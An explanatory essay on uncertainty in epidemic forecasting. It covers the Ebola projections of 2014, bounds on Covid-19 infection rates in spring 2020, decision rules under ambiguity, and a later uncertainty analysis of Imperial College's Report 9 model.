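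Other groups besides CDC also projected too many cases. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no further response had overestimated the number of cases. The percentage error rose by 29 percent with each extra week of projection. It was 90 percent lower in models that restrained growth in some way.

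The response may still have been important. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that cases in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, fell after many patients were isolated in late September and bodies were promptly removed, but it finds no single explanation for the country's success. The projection was probably too high even for the scenario it assumed, but nobody can say by how much.

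### Whether a wider range would have weakened the warning

Some experts objected as soon as the projection appeared. In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), Peter Piot, who co-discovered the virus, said the uncertainty over four months was enormous and the estimate was not useful. Adam Kucharski said a single number could not capture that uncertainty, even with caveats.

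Meltzer had a political reason for preferring a single number. He told AP a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly answered an economist's range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Keiji Fukuda, who had worked with Meltzer on the 1999 estimate and was by then at the World Health Organization, thought the projection had pushed countries to do more. Aaron King of the University of Michigan worried that people would lose confidence in public health if dire predictions kept proving wrong.

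Being honest about the uncertainty may not have required giving up urgency. At the slower doubling times, the projection was still 250,000 cases, when fewer than 4,000 had been recorded. Even the 35,000 cases from the slowest growth curve above would have justified a large response.

The team's estimate of the effect of delay was also more robust than the totals. They simulated a programme that raised the share of patients in treatment units to 70 percent over 90 days. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if it began on 23 September and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. A month's delay roughly tripled the peak, about as expected if cases double every 19 days. A 30-day delay multiplies cases by 4 if they double every 15 days and by 2.8 if they double every 20 days, a far smaller difference than the fivefold one in the January totals. Underreporting affects both peaks about equally,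 so it has little effect on their ratio.

### Sampling the parameters and refitting the model

*Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2015) represented uncertainty more fully. Its model included early and late stages of illness, as well as transmission at funerals. The researchers gave each parameter a realistic range, such as 8 to 10 days for incubation and 1 to 3 days from death to burial. They drew 1,000 sets of values for each country by Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo sampling that spreads the draws evenly over each range.

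For each set, the researchers refitted the transmission rate and the share of patients who die to the cumulative cases and deaths reported up to 1 October. This removed combinations that contradicted the observed growth, a danger shown in the worked example. The remaining curves fitted the data about equally well but diverged widely afterwards. The researchers published the whole envelope of curves instead of a confidence interval. Although the envelope came from sampling, it has no probability attached, so it is closer to a bounded range than to a credible interval.

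Much of the range's width came from a correction factor, $k$, which the researchers varied from 0.001 to 1. It combines the share of cases reported with the share of the population at risk. The model's reported cases cannot exceed $k$ times the population. For Liberia, the best fit had a $k$ of 0.0024, which sets a ceiling of about 10,300 cases, so the modeled epidemic slows early. Correcting only for underreporting by a factor of 2.5 gives a $k$ of 0.4 and a ceiling of 1.7 million cases, which is far too high to slow the modeled epidemic. When Eisenberg and colleagues tried this, the model overestimated almost as badly as with no correction.

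The best-fitting curves correctly projected that the epidemic would slow in Liberia and continue to grow in Sierra Leone through November. But Eisenberg and colleagues had a month more data than CDC. When they fitted the model to data for all three countries up to 1 September, $k$ was 0.38 and the forecasts were about the same with or without it. $k$ fell to 0.0018 only after they added the September data. With a single best fit at the end of August, they would therefore have made much the same mistake as CDC. An envelope would probably have included an early slowdown, because many values of $k$ fit the early data, but it could not have shown how likely that slowdown was.

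### When a 99 percent interval is right a quarter of the time

Eisenberg and colleagues avoided ordinary confidence intervals partly because they had fitted their model to cumulative counts. The weekly numbers were hard to use because reclassified cases sometimes made the total fall. But King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) showed in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that cumulative counts can make a fit look much more certain than it is.

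They simulated 500 epidemics at each of three levels of reporting error, using a stochastic SEIR model with a known R0. They then estimated R0 by fitting a deterministic version of the model to the weekly counts and, separately, to the running totals. Both sets of estimates were accurate on average, but the 99 percent confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true R0 only about 25 percent of the time.

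Fitting a model to running totals of cases understates uncertainty, partly because errors carry over. If a clinic reports 20 cases too many in one week, every later total is also 20 too high, but the usual fitting methods treat each total's error as independent. Running totals also form a smooth curve, which makes the reports seem less noisy than they are. Any deterministic model also leaves out chance in transmission, so the uncertainty in its forecasts grows too slowly over time.

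King and colleagues recommend fitting stochastic models to the weekly case counts. When they did this for Sierra Leone, the forecast range was much wider and grew over time. Including randomness also made it easier to see where the SEIR model was wrong. In Guinea and Liberia, actual case counts varied less from week to week than the simulations did, so they advised scepticism about the model's forecasts for those two countries.

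Chretien and colleagues found that intervals for R0 in the published Ebola studies were typically about 85 percent narrower when modellers had used cumulative counts. The comparison covers only 16 estimates from a few studies, but it agrees with the simulations. In September 2014, the month of the CDC projection, *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* warned against fitting cumulative counts.

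That projection had no confidence interval, so this criticism does not apply to it directly. But an interval calculated by the method King and colleagues tested could have been worse than none, because it would have put a narrow range around a growth rate that was about to change.

Intervals based on weekly counts can also be unreliable. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (2026) examines a common method that assumes case counts vary only as much as a Poisson distribution allows. Allowing for more variation left the estimates unchanged but made the intervals much wider. In the paper's influenza and Covid-19 examples, the original 95 percent intervals were too narrow to distinguish from the estimates on a graph.

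## How many people had been infected in spring 2020

In April 2020, governments did not know what share of their populations had caught the Covid-19 virus. They needed this figure to estimate how many people were still susceptible and what share of infected people died. Health agencies published counts of positive tests, but few people had taken a test, most people who took one were ill, and the tests missed some infections.

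In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, the economists Manski and Molinari (2020) examined what test counts alone could establish about infections in Illinois, New York and Italy. They used partial identification, which combines data with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept and finds every answer consistent with both. The result is usually a range instead of a single number.

### From test counts to bounds

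On any date, each person has tested positive, tested negative or not taken a test. By the law of total probability, the infection rate in the whole population is the infection rate in each of these groups multiplied by the group's share of the population, added together. Let $t$ be the share of people who have taken a test and $y$ the share of those people who tested positive. If positive results are always correct,

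$$\text{infection rate} = ty + t(1-y)m + (1-t)u.$$

Here $m$ is the share of people with negative results who were infected after all, and $u$ is the infection rate among people who have not taken a test. The data give only $t$ and $y$. In New York on 6 April, 1.7 percent of people had taken a test and 40.8 percent of them were positive, so the infection rate was

$$0.007 + 0.010\,m + 0.983\,u.$$

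Each further assumption limits $m$ or $u$, with the following effect on the range for New York.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Lowest infection rate | Highest infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results are correct | 0.7% | 100% |
| Between 10 and 40 percent of negative results are wrong | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| Untested people are infected no more often than tested people | 0.8% | 64.5% |
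| At least a quarter of infections cause no symptoms | 1.1% | 64.5% |

Manski and Molinari had little evidence for the range of 10 to 40 percent for $m$. They cited press reports of what medical experts believed and a study of rapid influenza tests, in which about 15 percent of negative results were wrong. The choice hardly matters at this stage, because so few New Yorkers had taken a test that the range for the infection rate would still be 98 percentage points wide even if $m$ were known exactly.

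Nearly all of the narrowing comes from assuming that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people. This is hard to dispute, since most places reserved tests for people who had symptoms or had been close to a known case. Of the New Yorkers tested, 40.8 percent were positive, and up to 40 percent of the remaining 59.2 percent could have been infected despite testing negative. The infection rate among tested people was therefore at most 64.5 percent, which is also the ceiling for untested people, and so for everybody. This ceiling depends heavily on the accuracy of the tests, and would have been 40.8 percent if every negative result had been correct.

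The last assumption came from Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, who guessed that 25 to 50 percent of infections caused no symptoms. If everyone tested had symptoms, total infections must be at least a third higher than infections among tested people. Manski and Molinari included this step as an illustration and did not endorse it.

Without the last step, the ranges for 6 April were 0.1 to 51.7 percent in Illinois and 0.3 to 51.0 percent in Italy. Because the share of people who have ever been infected cannot fall, an upper bound for one date also applies to all earlier dates. This lowered Italy's upper bound for 23 March from 53.9 to 51.0 percent.

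The ranges were wide but still informative about how deadly the virus was. In Italy, 12.5 percent of confirmed cases had died by 6 April. Dividing deaths by the highest and lowest possible numbers of infections gives a fatality rate between 0.1 and 8.6 percent, so the rate among confirmed cases overstated the rate among all infected people. This calculation assumes that Italy had counted its Covid-19 deaths correctly, and it leaves out people who were already infected but died later.

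### Calculated bounds and chosen bounds

New York's data and the first three assumptions are consistent with every infection rate from 0.8 to 64.5 percent and with no rate outside that range. Someone who thinks the true figure was 70 percent therefore has to say which assumption is wrong. A range between two model runs does not rule out the rates outside it. Suppose a modeller guessed that 1 to 5 percent of untested New Yorkers were infected and that a quarter of negative results were wrong. The formula would then give a range of about 2 to 6 percent. This narrower range reflects only the modeller's guess about $u$, and the data do not rule out a higher value.

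Manski and Molinari similarly object that ordinary sensitivity analysis often reports results under several strong assumptions, when there is no good reason to think any of them is realistic.

However, the limits on $m$ were also chosen, and Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, showed that this choice had a large effect. If up to 40 percent of negative results can be wrong, the ceiling can never fall below 40 percent, even where every test is negative. If 10 percent of tests were positive, the assumption would put the infection rate among tested people at 19 to 46 percent. The tests would then have detected only 22 to 53 percent of those infections, a far smaller share than experts believed.

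Stoye instead bounded sensitivity, the share of infected people that a test detects. The medical literature of the time supported a range of 70 to 95 percent. If sensitivity is $s$, the infection rate among tested people is $y/s$, so the ceiling is $y/0.7$. For 24 April, this lowered the ceiling from 61.8 to 51.9 percent in New York, from 52.5 to 29.9 percent in Illinois and from 47.1 to 16.9 percent in Italy.

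These differences affected two debates at the time. Some commentators argued that so many people had already been infected that the epidemic would soon run out of new victims. With an R0 of 2.3, an epidemic begins to shrink once about 57 percent of people are immune. Stoye's upper bound for New York was below that level, while the original was above it. Others argued that Covid-19 was no deadlier than influenza, which kills roughly 0.1 percent of the people it infects. The original bounds for Italy allowed a fatality rate of 0.10 percent, but Stoye's put it at 0.26 percent or higher. Both analyses used the same test counts and the same assumption about untested people, so the improvement came entirely from placing bounds on a quantity that doctors had measured.

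### What the antibody surveys found

Antibodies in the blood reveal past infections, including those nobody tested for at the time. An April survey found that 14.0 percent of people in New York State had been infected, and 22.7 percent in New York City, according to *Utility of Newborn Dried Blood Spots to Ascertain Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*. *The serological prevalence of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection in patients with chronic myeloid leukemia* reports that Italy's national survey of 64,660 people between May and July found that 2.5 percent had been infected. The regional figures ranged from 0.3 percent in Sicily and Sardinia to 7.5 percent in Lombardy. The table compares these results with the bounds for 24 April.

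| | New York State | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Manski and Molinari | 1.7% to 61.8% | 0.6% to 47.1% |
| Stoye, infected people at least as likely to be tested | 1.5% to 51.9% | 0.3% to 16.9% |
| Stoye, infected people with at least five times the odds | 1.5% to 22.4% | 0.3% to 5.1% |
| Antibody survey | 14.0% | 2.5% |

All of the ranges contain the survey result, but this is weak evidence for the widest ones, which would have contained almost any plausible result. The surveys may also have missed some infections. New York's survey recruited shoppers at grocery stores, so it would have missed people who were staying at home. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* notes that mild infections may produce a weaker antibody response and that antibodies may fade. But these problems would have to be enormous for the true figure to be near 60 percent in New York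 or 40 percent in Italy.

The third row of the table adds a stronger assumption, that the odds of taking a test were at least five times as high for infected people as for others. Working backwards from the surveys suggests that the true ratio was about four to eight in New York and six to nine in Italy, if the tests detected 70 to 95 percent of infections. This assumption was roughly right and would have given much more useful ranges, but nobody could have confirmed it from the test counts available in April.

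Another strong assumption did less well, giving a lower bound just above the survey's estimate for New York State. Of 33 women who tested positive on admission to give birth at a New York City hospital that spring, 29 had no symptoms. If the same share of all infections caused no symptoms, the state's lower bound for 24 April would rise from 1.7 to 14.1 percent. But some of the women may have developed symptoms later, and pregnant women are younger than the average New Yorker, so a lower bound based on such evidence can easily exceed the true value.

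### What narrower estimates relied on

Other researchers obtained much narrower ranges by assuming more. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* modelled how people came to be tested in each US state, and warns policymakers that the bounds would be wider if they allowed for doubt about the model. Hortaçsu, Liu and Schwieg assumed that travellers from the first centres of the epidemic were equally likely to be infected wherever they went. They concluded that tests had confirmed only 4 percent of US infections by 13 March, according to NBER's *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* (2020). They, too, described their results as very sensitive to the assumptions.

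Additional data can narrow a range without such assumptions. Aspelund and Droste applied partial identification to Iceland, which had tested a random sample of residents as well as people with symptoms. They found that between 89 and 93 percent of infections had gone undetected before doctors widened the criteria for testing. The range is narrow because random screening provides evidence about people whom ordinary testing leaves out. Manski and Molinari had called for random testing for the same reason.

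Infections can also be estimated from deaths. *Inferring True COVID19 Infection Rates From Deaths* estimated that 4 to 29 percent of New York State's residents had been infected by early May 2020, with 11 percent the most likely figure. This range is less than half as wide as the one from test counts and contains the survey result. But the method requires a fatality rate, which is one of the things people wanted to calculate from the infection count.

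A probabilistic analysis can account for all of these considerations. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* applied one to the whole country and estimated that 1.9 percent of Americans had been infected by 18 April, with infections 3 to 20 times the number of confirmed cases. The surveys later implied a ratio of about ten in New York and, according to *Occupational Exposure in the Lombardy Region (Italy) to SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, six in Italy. Neither figure directly tests the national estimate, but both suggest that its range was reasonable, and that range was far more useful to a planner than a ceiling of 50 percent.

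Bayesian estimates could still differ long after the first wave. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic* estimated that 28 percent of Americans had been infected by 1 January 2021. Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, anchored their model on random testing in Indiana and Ohio and estimated about 20 percent by early March 2021. The share of people ever infected could not have fallen that much in two months, so at least one of the estimates was substantially wrong.

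### A prior that the data cannot correct

Bollinger and van Hasselt (2020), in *Estimating the cumulative rate of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, used a small Bayesian model that shows where such disagreements can come from. Let $q$ be the share of infections that a test misses, and let $k$ be the chance that an uninfected person takes a test divided by the chance that an infected person does. Bayes' rule then gives

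$$\text{infection rate} = \frac{yk}{1-q-y(1-k)}.$$

In North Carolina, 7.05 percent of more than 2.6 million test results were positive by 14 September 2020. If testing was random and perfectly accurate, the infection rate was 7.05 percent. If testing was random but missed about 20 percent of infections, the rate was 8.9 percent. If tests missed that many infections and uninfected people were only a quarter as likely as infected people to take one, the rate was 2.4 percent.

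So many results determine $y$ almost exactly but give practically no information about $k$ or $q$. The posterior for the infection rate therefore has roughly the same shape as the prior for $k$, and more testing of the same kind would not change that. In the worked example, by contrast, early case counts ruled out most combinations of parameters.

Bollinger and van Hasselt tried two priors for $k$, both based on the argument that it was probably below 0.8. One spreads 90 percent of the probability evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the other peaks at 0.6. With New York's test results of 24 April, the first prior gives a 22 percent chance that no more than 14 percent of people had been infected, which is the figure the survey found. The second gives about 2 percent. Bollinger and van Hasselt designed these priors for North Carolina in September, when tests were easier to get, and would presumably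 have chosen others for New York in April. But someone who read only the second result would have thought the true figure very unlikely because of the choice of prior, which test counts could not have corrected.

### The case for withholding a distribution

In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude." An analyst can always get a more precise answer by assuming more, but fewer people will have reason to believe it. Manski applies the same reasoning to probabilities, because a subjective distribution assumes knowledge that a planner may not have. Some Bayesians suggest a default prior in such cases, but they disagree on which one, and the choice can change the decision.

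A Bayesian could reply that the judgements behind bounds are often crude. Manski and Molinari's assumption allowed for 40 percent of negative results being wrong but ruled out 41 percent. Few people hold beliefs like that, and a distribution can lower the probability gradually instead. Bounds also leave out evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. In April 2020, there were good reasons to think that the share of New Yorkers who had been infected was more likely to be 10 percent than 60 percent, but the interval doesn't reflect this.

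The most serious objection to giving bounds without probabilities is that planners must decide whether to lift restrictions before everyone agrees on the infection rate. If one policy is better when few people have been infected and another is better when many have, planners must somehow weigh the two possibilities, even if nobody states the weights. Stoye accepts that wide bounds often leave several actions open and that choosing among them requires a further criterion. The CDC team that declined to assign probabilities to influenza attack rates in 1999 left planners in the same position.

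### Decision rules that need no probabilities

Manski proposes using a rule that works without probabilities. The decision maker first discards any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Two well-known rules for choosing among the rest are maximin and minimax regret. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an action's result and the best result achievable in the same circumstances.

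Suppose that a government has three options and that either 5 percent or 40 percent of people have been infected. The costs below, in billions of dollars, are invented and include illness and economic damage.

| | Cost if 5% infected | Cost if 40% infected | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep restrictions | 80 | 75 | 80 | 40 |
| Relax them partly | 95 | 50 | 95 | 15 |
| Lift them | 120 | 35 | 120 | 40 |

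The maximin choice is to keep the restrictions, because their worst-case cost, \$80 billion, is the lowest among the three options. Lifting them would save \$40 billion if 40 percent of people had been infected, but the maximin choice would be the same even if that saving were much larger. Britain's practice of planning for a reasonable worst case has a similar effect. The minimax regret choice is partial relaxation, which costs at most \$15 billion more than the best option in either case.

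Under minimax regret, adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. For example, a fourth option might be to drop every precaution, even in hospitals, which would cost 200 if 5 percent had been infected and 5 if 40 percent had. Its largest regret is 120, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of partial relaxation to 45, while that of lifting restrictions stays at 40, so the rule now recommends lifting them. Many decision theorists think that an option nobody would choose should not affect the choice among the others, and it never does under maximin or expected cost with fixed probabilities.

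Manski also suggests adaptive diversification, in which different places adopt different policies and governments shift towards whichever works better. Suppose the only options in the example are keeping and lifting restrictions. Applying either one everywhere has a maximum regret of 40. If half the country does each, the regret is 20 whichever infection rate is true, and comparing the two halves provides evidence for the next decision. This calculation assumes that regions do not affect each other, but infected people travel from places without restrictions to places that have them.

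Sometimes bounds determine the best choice without any of these rules. Stoye's upper bound for Italy on 24 April was 16.9 percent, which excludes the example's 40 percent case. Only the 5 percent case would remain, and keeping restrictions would be best. Manski and Molinari's upper bound of 47.1 percent would have left the choice open because it allows both cases.

### Distributions for some inputs and bounds for others

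An analyst can also use distributions where evidence supports them and bounds elsewhere. One way is a probability box, a pair of curves that give the lowest and highest probability that a quantity is below each possible value. It extends the method of Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya described earlier.

For New York on 24 April, an analyst might treat every test sensitivity from 70 to 95 percent as equally probable, because laboratories had studied it, and assume only that infected people were at least as likely as others to be tested. Each random draw of the sensitivity then gives a range of infection rates. A sensitivity of 80 percent, for example, gives 1.8 to 45.4 percent. Across all draws, the probability that more than 45 percent of people had been infected is between 0 and 43 percent, and the probability that more than 52 percent had been infected is zero. Adding a single prior for how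 people came to be tested would reduce the range of 0 to 43 percent to one number, but nearly all of the added precision would come from that prior.

A planner can also repeat the Bayesian calculation with a set of plausible priors, which Stoye mentions as a compromise for people who find simple bounds too coarse but do not want to commit to one distribution. This gives a range of probabilities, which may be enough for a decision. With the three original options in the example, keeping restrictions has the lowest expected loss if the probability of the 5 percent case is above 62.5 percent. Lifting them is best if it is below 37.5 percent, and partial relaxation is best in between. If the plausible priors give probabilities from 65 to 90 percent, keeping restrictions is best under all of them, and the planner does not need to choose among the priors. If the probabilities run from 50 to 80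 percent, the planner can rule out lifting restrictions but still needs better evidence or a further rule to choose between the other two options.

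## Imperial College's Report 9 and the later test of its model

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), whose projections helped persuade ministers to impose the lockdown. *Report 9* projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything about it, and about 250,000 under the best policy that only slowed the epidemic. The team showed uncertainty by running its model at several fixed values of a few inputs. Later that year, another team ran the same model thousands of times with probability distributions on its inputs, so the two methods can be compared on one model.

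### A grid of R0 values and intensive-care thresholds

The model, which the team later released as CovidSim, simulates individual people. Each has an age, a household and often a school or workplace, and can catch the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community. The team had built it for influenza and adapted it to what they knew about the new virus.

The strictest policy in the report combined four measures: home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households, social distancing by everyone, and closure of schools and universities. The first two stayed in force throughout. The other two began when the weekly number of new Covid-19 patients in intensive care passed a threshold, and stopped when that number fell to a quarter of the threshold. The table shows projected deaths over two years for some of the values the team tried.

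| R0 | No measures | All four, threshold 60 | All four, threshold 200 | All four, threshold 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 14,000 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 48,000 |

Without any measures, the highest death toll is only a third above the lowest, mainly because most people catch the virus at any of these R0 values. With all four measures, deaths range from 5,600 to 48,000, a ratio of almost nine. Most of that spread comes from the threshold, which the government chooses. Raising it from 60 to 400 at least quadruples deaths, while raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 only about doubles them. With the threshold fixed at 60, the range is 5,600 to 12,000 deaths, and this much narrower range reflects uncertainty about the virus rather than the choice of policy.

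The grid was also incomplete, because only a second table, limited to an R0 of 2.4, varied the point at which the measures were lifted. Lifting them when intensive-care cases fell to a quarter of a threshold of 400 gave 39,000 deaths. Lifting them at three-quarters gave 51,000, already more than the 48,000 in the main table. If early lifting had the same proportional effect at an R0 of 2.6, deaths would reach about 63,000.

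Ferguson and colleagues held severity fixed in these tables, assuming that 0.9 percent of infected people would die, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.4 to 1.4 percent. For an epidemic without measures at an R0 of 2.4, that interval gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, a far wider range than the 410,000 to 550,000 in the table. Severity matters less when intensive-care admissions trigger the measures, because a more dangerous virus triggers them after fewer infections. The team reported that these policies were robust to uncertainty about severity.

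Report 9 describes "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the effectiveness of the measures and how far people would change their behaviour unprompted. Yet its tables hold the effectiveness of each measure at a single value. For example, they always assume that social distancing removes 75 percent of contacts outside home, school and work. Computing time can't fully explain this choice, because the main table alone needed 64 combinations of R0, threshold and policy.

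### Which conclusions had room for error

The report's most important finding was that slowing the epidemic without stopping it would overwhelm hospitals, and that conclusion did not require a probability distribution. With an R0 of 2.4, the best such policy needed about 60,000 intensive-care beds at the peak, and Britain could provide about 5,000. If the true fatality rate were 0.4 percent, and the report had overestimated demand for beds by the same factor as the fatality rate, the peak would still be about 27,000 beds, more than five times the supply.

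Other results had almost no margin. With all four measures, a threshold of 400 and an R0 of 2.4, the projected peak was 4,900 beds, 2 percent below a limit that was itself approximate. This gives a planner little reason to expect that the beds would suffice. Edeling and Crommelin, two of the researchers who later tested the model, use this kind of case to argue for error bars, because a single run can stay below a hard limit even when the chance of exceeding it is substantial.

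Ferguson and colleagues also wrote that the relative effectiveness of different policies was insensitive to R0 and to the thresholds, but their results contain an exception at the lowest threshold in the table. With an R0 of 2.4, adding school and university closures to case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing for people over 70 slightly increases the reduction in peak bed demand, from 67 to 69 percent. With an R0 of 2.2, adding the closures shrinks the reduction from 69 to 48 percent.

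Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the model and found that school closures raised total deaths because of a second wave. Closures suppressed the first wave so well that many people were still susceptible when the measures ended, and the later wave reached older people after their own protection had stopped. Total deaths rose at both the low and high R0 values, from about 258,000 to 363,000 at 2.4. The results for peak bed demand differed between the two runs, so a reader needed both to see which finding depended on R0.

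### From 940 inputs to 19

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned a team led by Peter Coveney of University College London to examine the model. The team published its findings in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021). The team reproduced the March results exactly with the original code, but did most of its work on the public version.

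They counted 940 inputs. That number overstates the difficulty, because it counts every entry of every list and includes many inputs, such as those for vaccination, that had no role in the Covid-19 runs. With advice from Imperial, they picked 60 to examine. Three exploratory rounds, one each for interventions, the disease and the geography of contacts, reduced these to the 19 that affected deaths most. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution between limits taken from data or expert opinion. These are four of them.

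| Input | Value in Report 9 | Range sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Community contacts that remain under social distancing | 25% | 15% to 35% |
| Delay before a person with symptoms isolates | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days |
| Latent period | 4.6 days | 3 to 6 days |
| Households that comply with quarantine | 50% | 50% to 90% |

Edeling and colleagues treated R0 and the thresholds as part of the scenario rather than sampling them, and repeated the whole analysis for two sets of values. The first scenario had an R0 of 2.4, with measures switched on at 60 weekly intensive-care cases and off at 15. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for this combination. The second had an R0 of 2.6 and thresholds of 400 and 300. Both used all four measures, the package closest to what Britain did.

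### Choosing the runs adaptively

Trying every combination of a low and a high value for 19 inputs would take 524,288 runs, and adding a third value for each input would raise that to more than a billion. Edeling and colleagues were limited to 3,000 runs per scenario on a supercomputer in Poland, so they used adaptive sampling, which uses most of the runs on the inputs with the largest effect on the model's output.

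The method starts with one run with every input at the middle of its range. It then tries extra values for one input at a time and compares each new result with the prediction of a simple polynomial fitted to the runs so far. It permanently adds the points where the prediction is furthest off, refits the polynomial, and tries neighbouring possibilities, including changes to two or more important inputs together. If the polynomial's predictions are always close when an input is varied, that input stays at its middle value and uses no more runs. In the first scenario, the method explored many combinations of the important inputs before it tried a finer set of values for any single one.

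This method aims for the same distribution of results as Monte Carlo sampling, but its points are not drawn at random. For the average death toll alone, 3,000 random draws would have been enough to get within about 1 percent. The error of random sampling depends on the number of runs and the spread of the results, regardless of the number of inputs. The polynomial is more useful for finding which inputs the uncertainty comes from, which usually takes many more random runs.

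### Sobol indices

The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the variance in the results that the input accounts for by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[q \mid \xi_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the output, such as total deaths, and $\xi_i$ is the input. Averaging the output over all the other inputs gives one average for each value of $\xi_i$, and the numerator is the variance of those averages. If an output is the sum of two independent contributions with standard deviations of 3 and 4, their variances are 9 and 16 out of a total of 25, so the indices are 36 and 64 percent.

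When a model's output is a sum of the separate effects of its inputs, the indices add up to 100 percent. In CovidSim they added up to a little under 80 percent in the first scenario and about 90 percent in the second. The rest came from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a delay in isolating the sick presumably does more harm when social distancing is weak.

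The three most influential inputs were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before isolation and the latent period. Together they accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variance in deaths in the first scenario and 67 percent in the second. The latent period mattered most in the early weeks, because with R0 fixed a longer latent period makes the epidemic grow more slowly. After that, the other two mattered more. Both describe how people respond to the measures, which Report 9 had listed among its large uncertainties but held fixed.

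These shares depend on the sampled ranges as much as on the model. The delay before isolation had one of the widest ranges relative to its average, which raises its index. R0 has no index because it did not vary.

The indices also allow an estimate of what a low–high analysis could have achieved. If deaths behaved like the sums in the worked example, and the three inputs contributed equally to their 50 percent of the variance, moving all three together between their 5th and 95th percentiles would cover about 96 percent of outcomes, and moving only one would cover half. Two well-chosen runs might therefore have given most of the range in the first scenario. But the analyst would have needed to know which three inputs to move and how much of the variance they accounted for, and that information came from the 3,000 runs.

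### Where Report 9's figures fell

In the first scenario, Report 9's figure of 8,700 deaths lay near the lower edge of the 68 percent interval. About 16 percent of outcomes fall below that edge, so roughly five in six were worse than the published figure. The average was almost twice as high, and the long upper tail reached about 44,000 to 52,000 deaths. In the second scenario, the distribution was less lopsided, but Report 9's single run again lay at the lower edge of the interval. That run passed 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while some combinations of inputs reached that total in under 200 days.

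Report 9 gave a range of 5,600 to 12,000 deaths for a threshold of 60, and even the average of the new distribution is above that range. The range came from varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, which left out most of the uncertainty about deaths under this policy, just as the headline range for influenza in 1999 left out the uncertainty about death rates.

Part of the upward shift comes from the ranges Edeling and colleagues chose. The middle of their range for the delay before isolation is 2 days, twice the value in Report 9, and this delay was one of the three most influential inputs. Their range for quarantine compliance is skewed towards higher compliance, which would pull the average down, but compliance mattered less. The model's nonlinearity probably also raised the average, as it did in the worked example. Comparing the average with a run that sets every input to the middle of its range would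 separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the finding that Report 9 was too optimistic rests partly on a judgement that people would be slower to isolate than Imperial had assumed.

Edeling and colleagues also calculated how much the model magnified uncertainty. They divided the standard deviation of predicted deaths by the mean, which gave 61 percent in the first scenario and 39 percent in the second. The same ratio for the inputs averaged 19.5 percent, so relative uncertainty grew by a factor of 3.1 in the first scenario and 2.0 in the second.

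The team's press release, CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020), presented this as slight differences in the inputs growing by up to 300 percent, and described adjustments of up to 20 percent. The ranges in the final analysis were often much wider, as the table above shows. A factor of three is not a sign of an unstable model, because it compares the uncertainty in the output, which combines the effects of all 19 inputs, with the average uncertainty of a single input. Simply multiplying nine independent inputs, each with a relative uncertainty of 19.5 percent, would also produce a factor of about three.

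### The distribution still missed the observed deaths

Although the new distribution was wide, it did not match the deaths recorded in the UK. In the first scenario it was clearly too low. In the second it came closer but was still a poor fit, and in both the epidemic started too slowly. Varying the 19 inputs could not compensate for a wrong R0 or starting date. Changing the scenario shifted the results so much that Edeling and colleagues considered it crucial either to tune the scenario to data or to give it its own distribution.

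They add that Ferguson and colleagues never claimed their inputs would reproduce the deaths of the following months. The main message of Report 9 was that Britain would have to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Rice and colleagues point out that the report did not specifically model the lockdown that followed. Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020) reports that the lockdown began a week later than the simulated measures. If cases were doubling every three days, as Rice and colleagues think possible, a week's delay would allow five times as many infections.

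These differences explain much of the gap in total deaths, but not the slow start, because the people who died in the first weeks had caught the virus before the measures began. Those early deaths are therefore a fair test of the model's initial conditions, which proved inaccurate.

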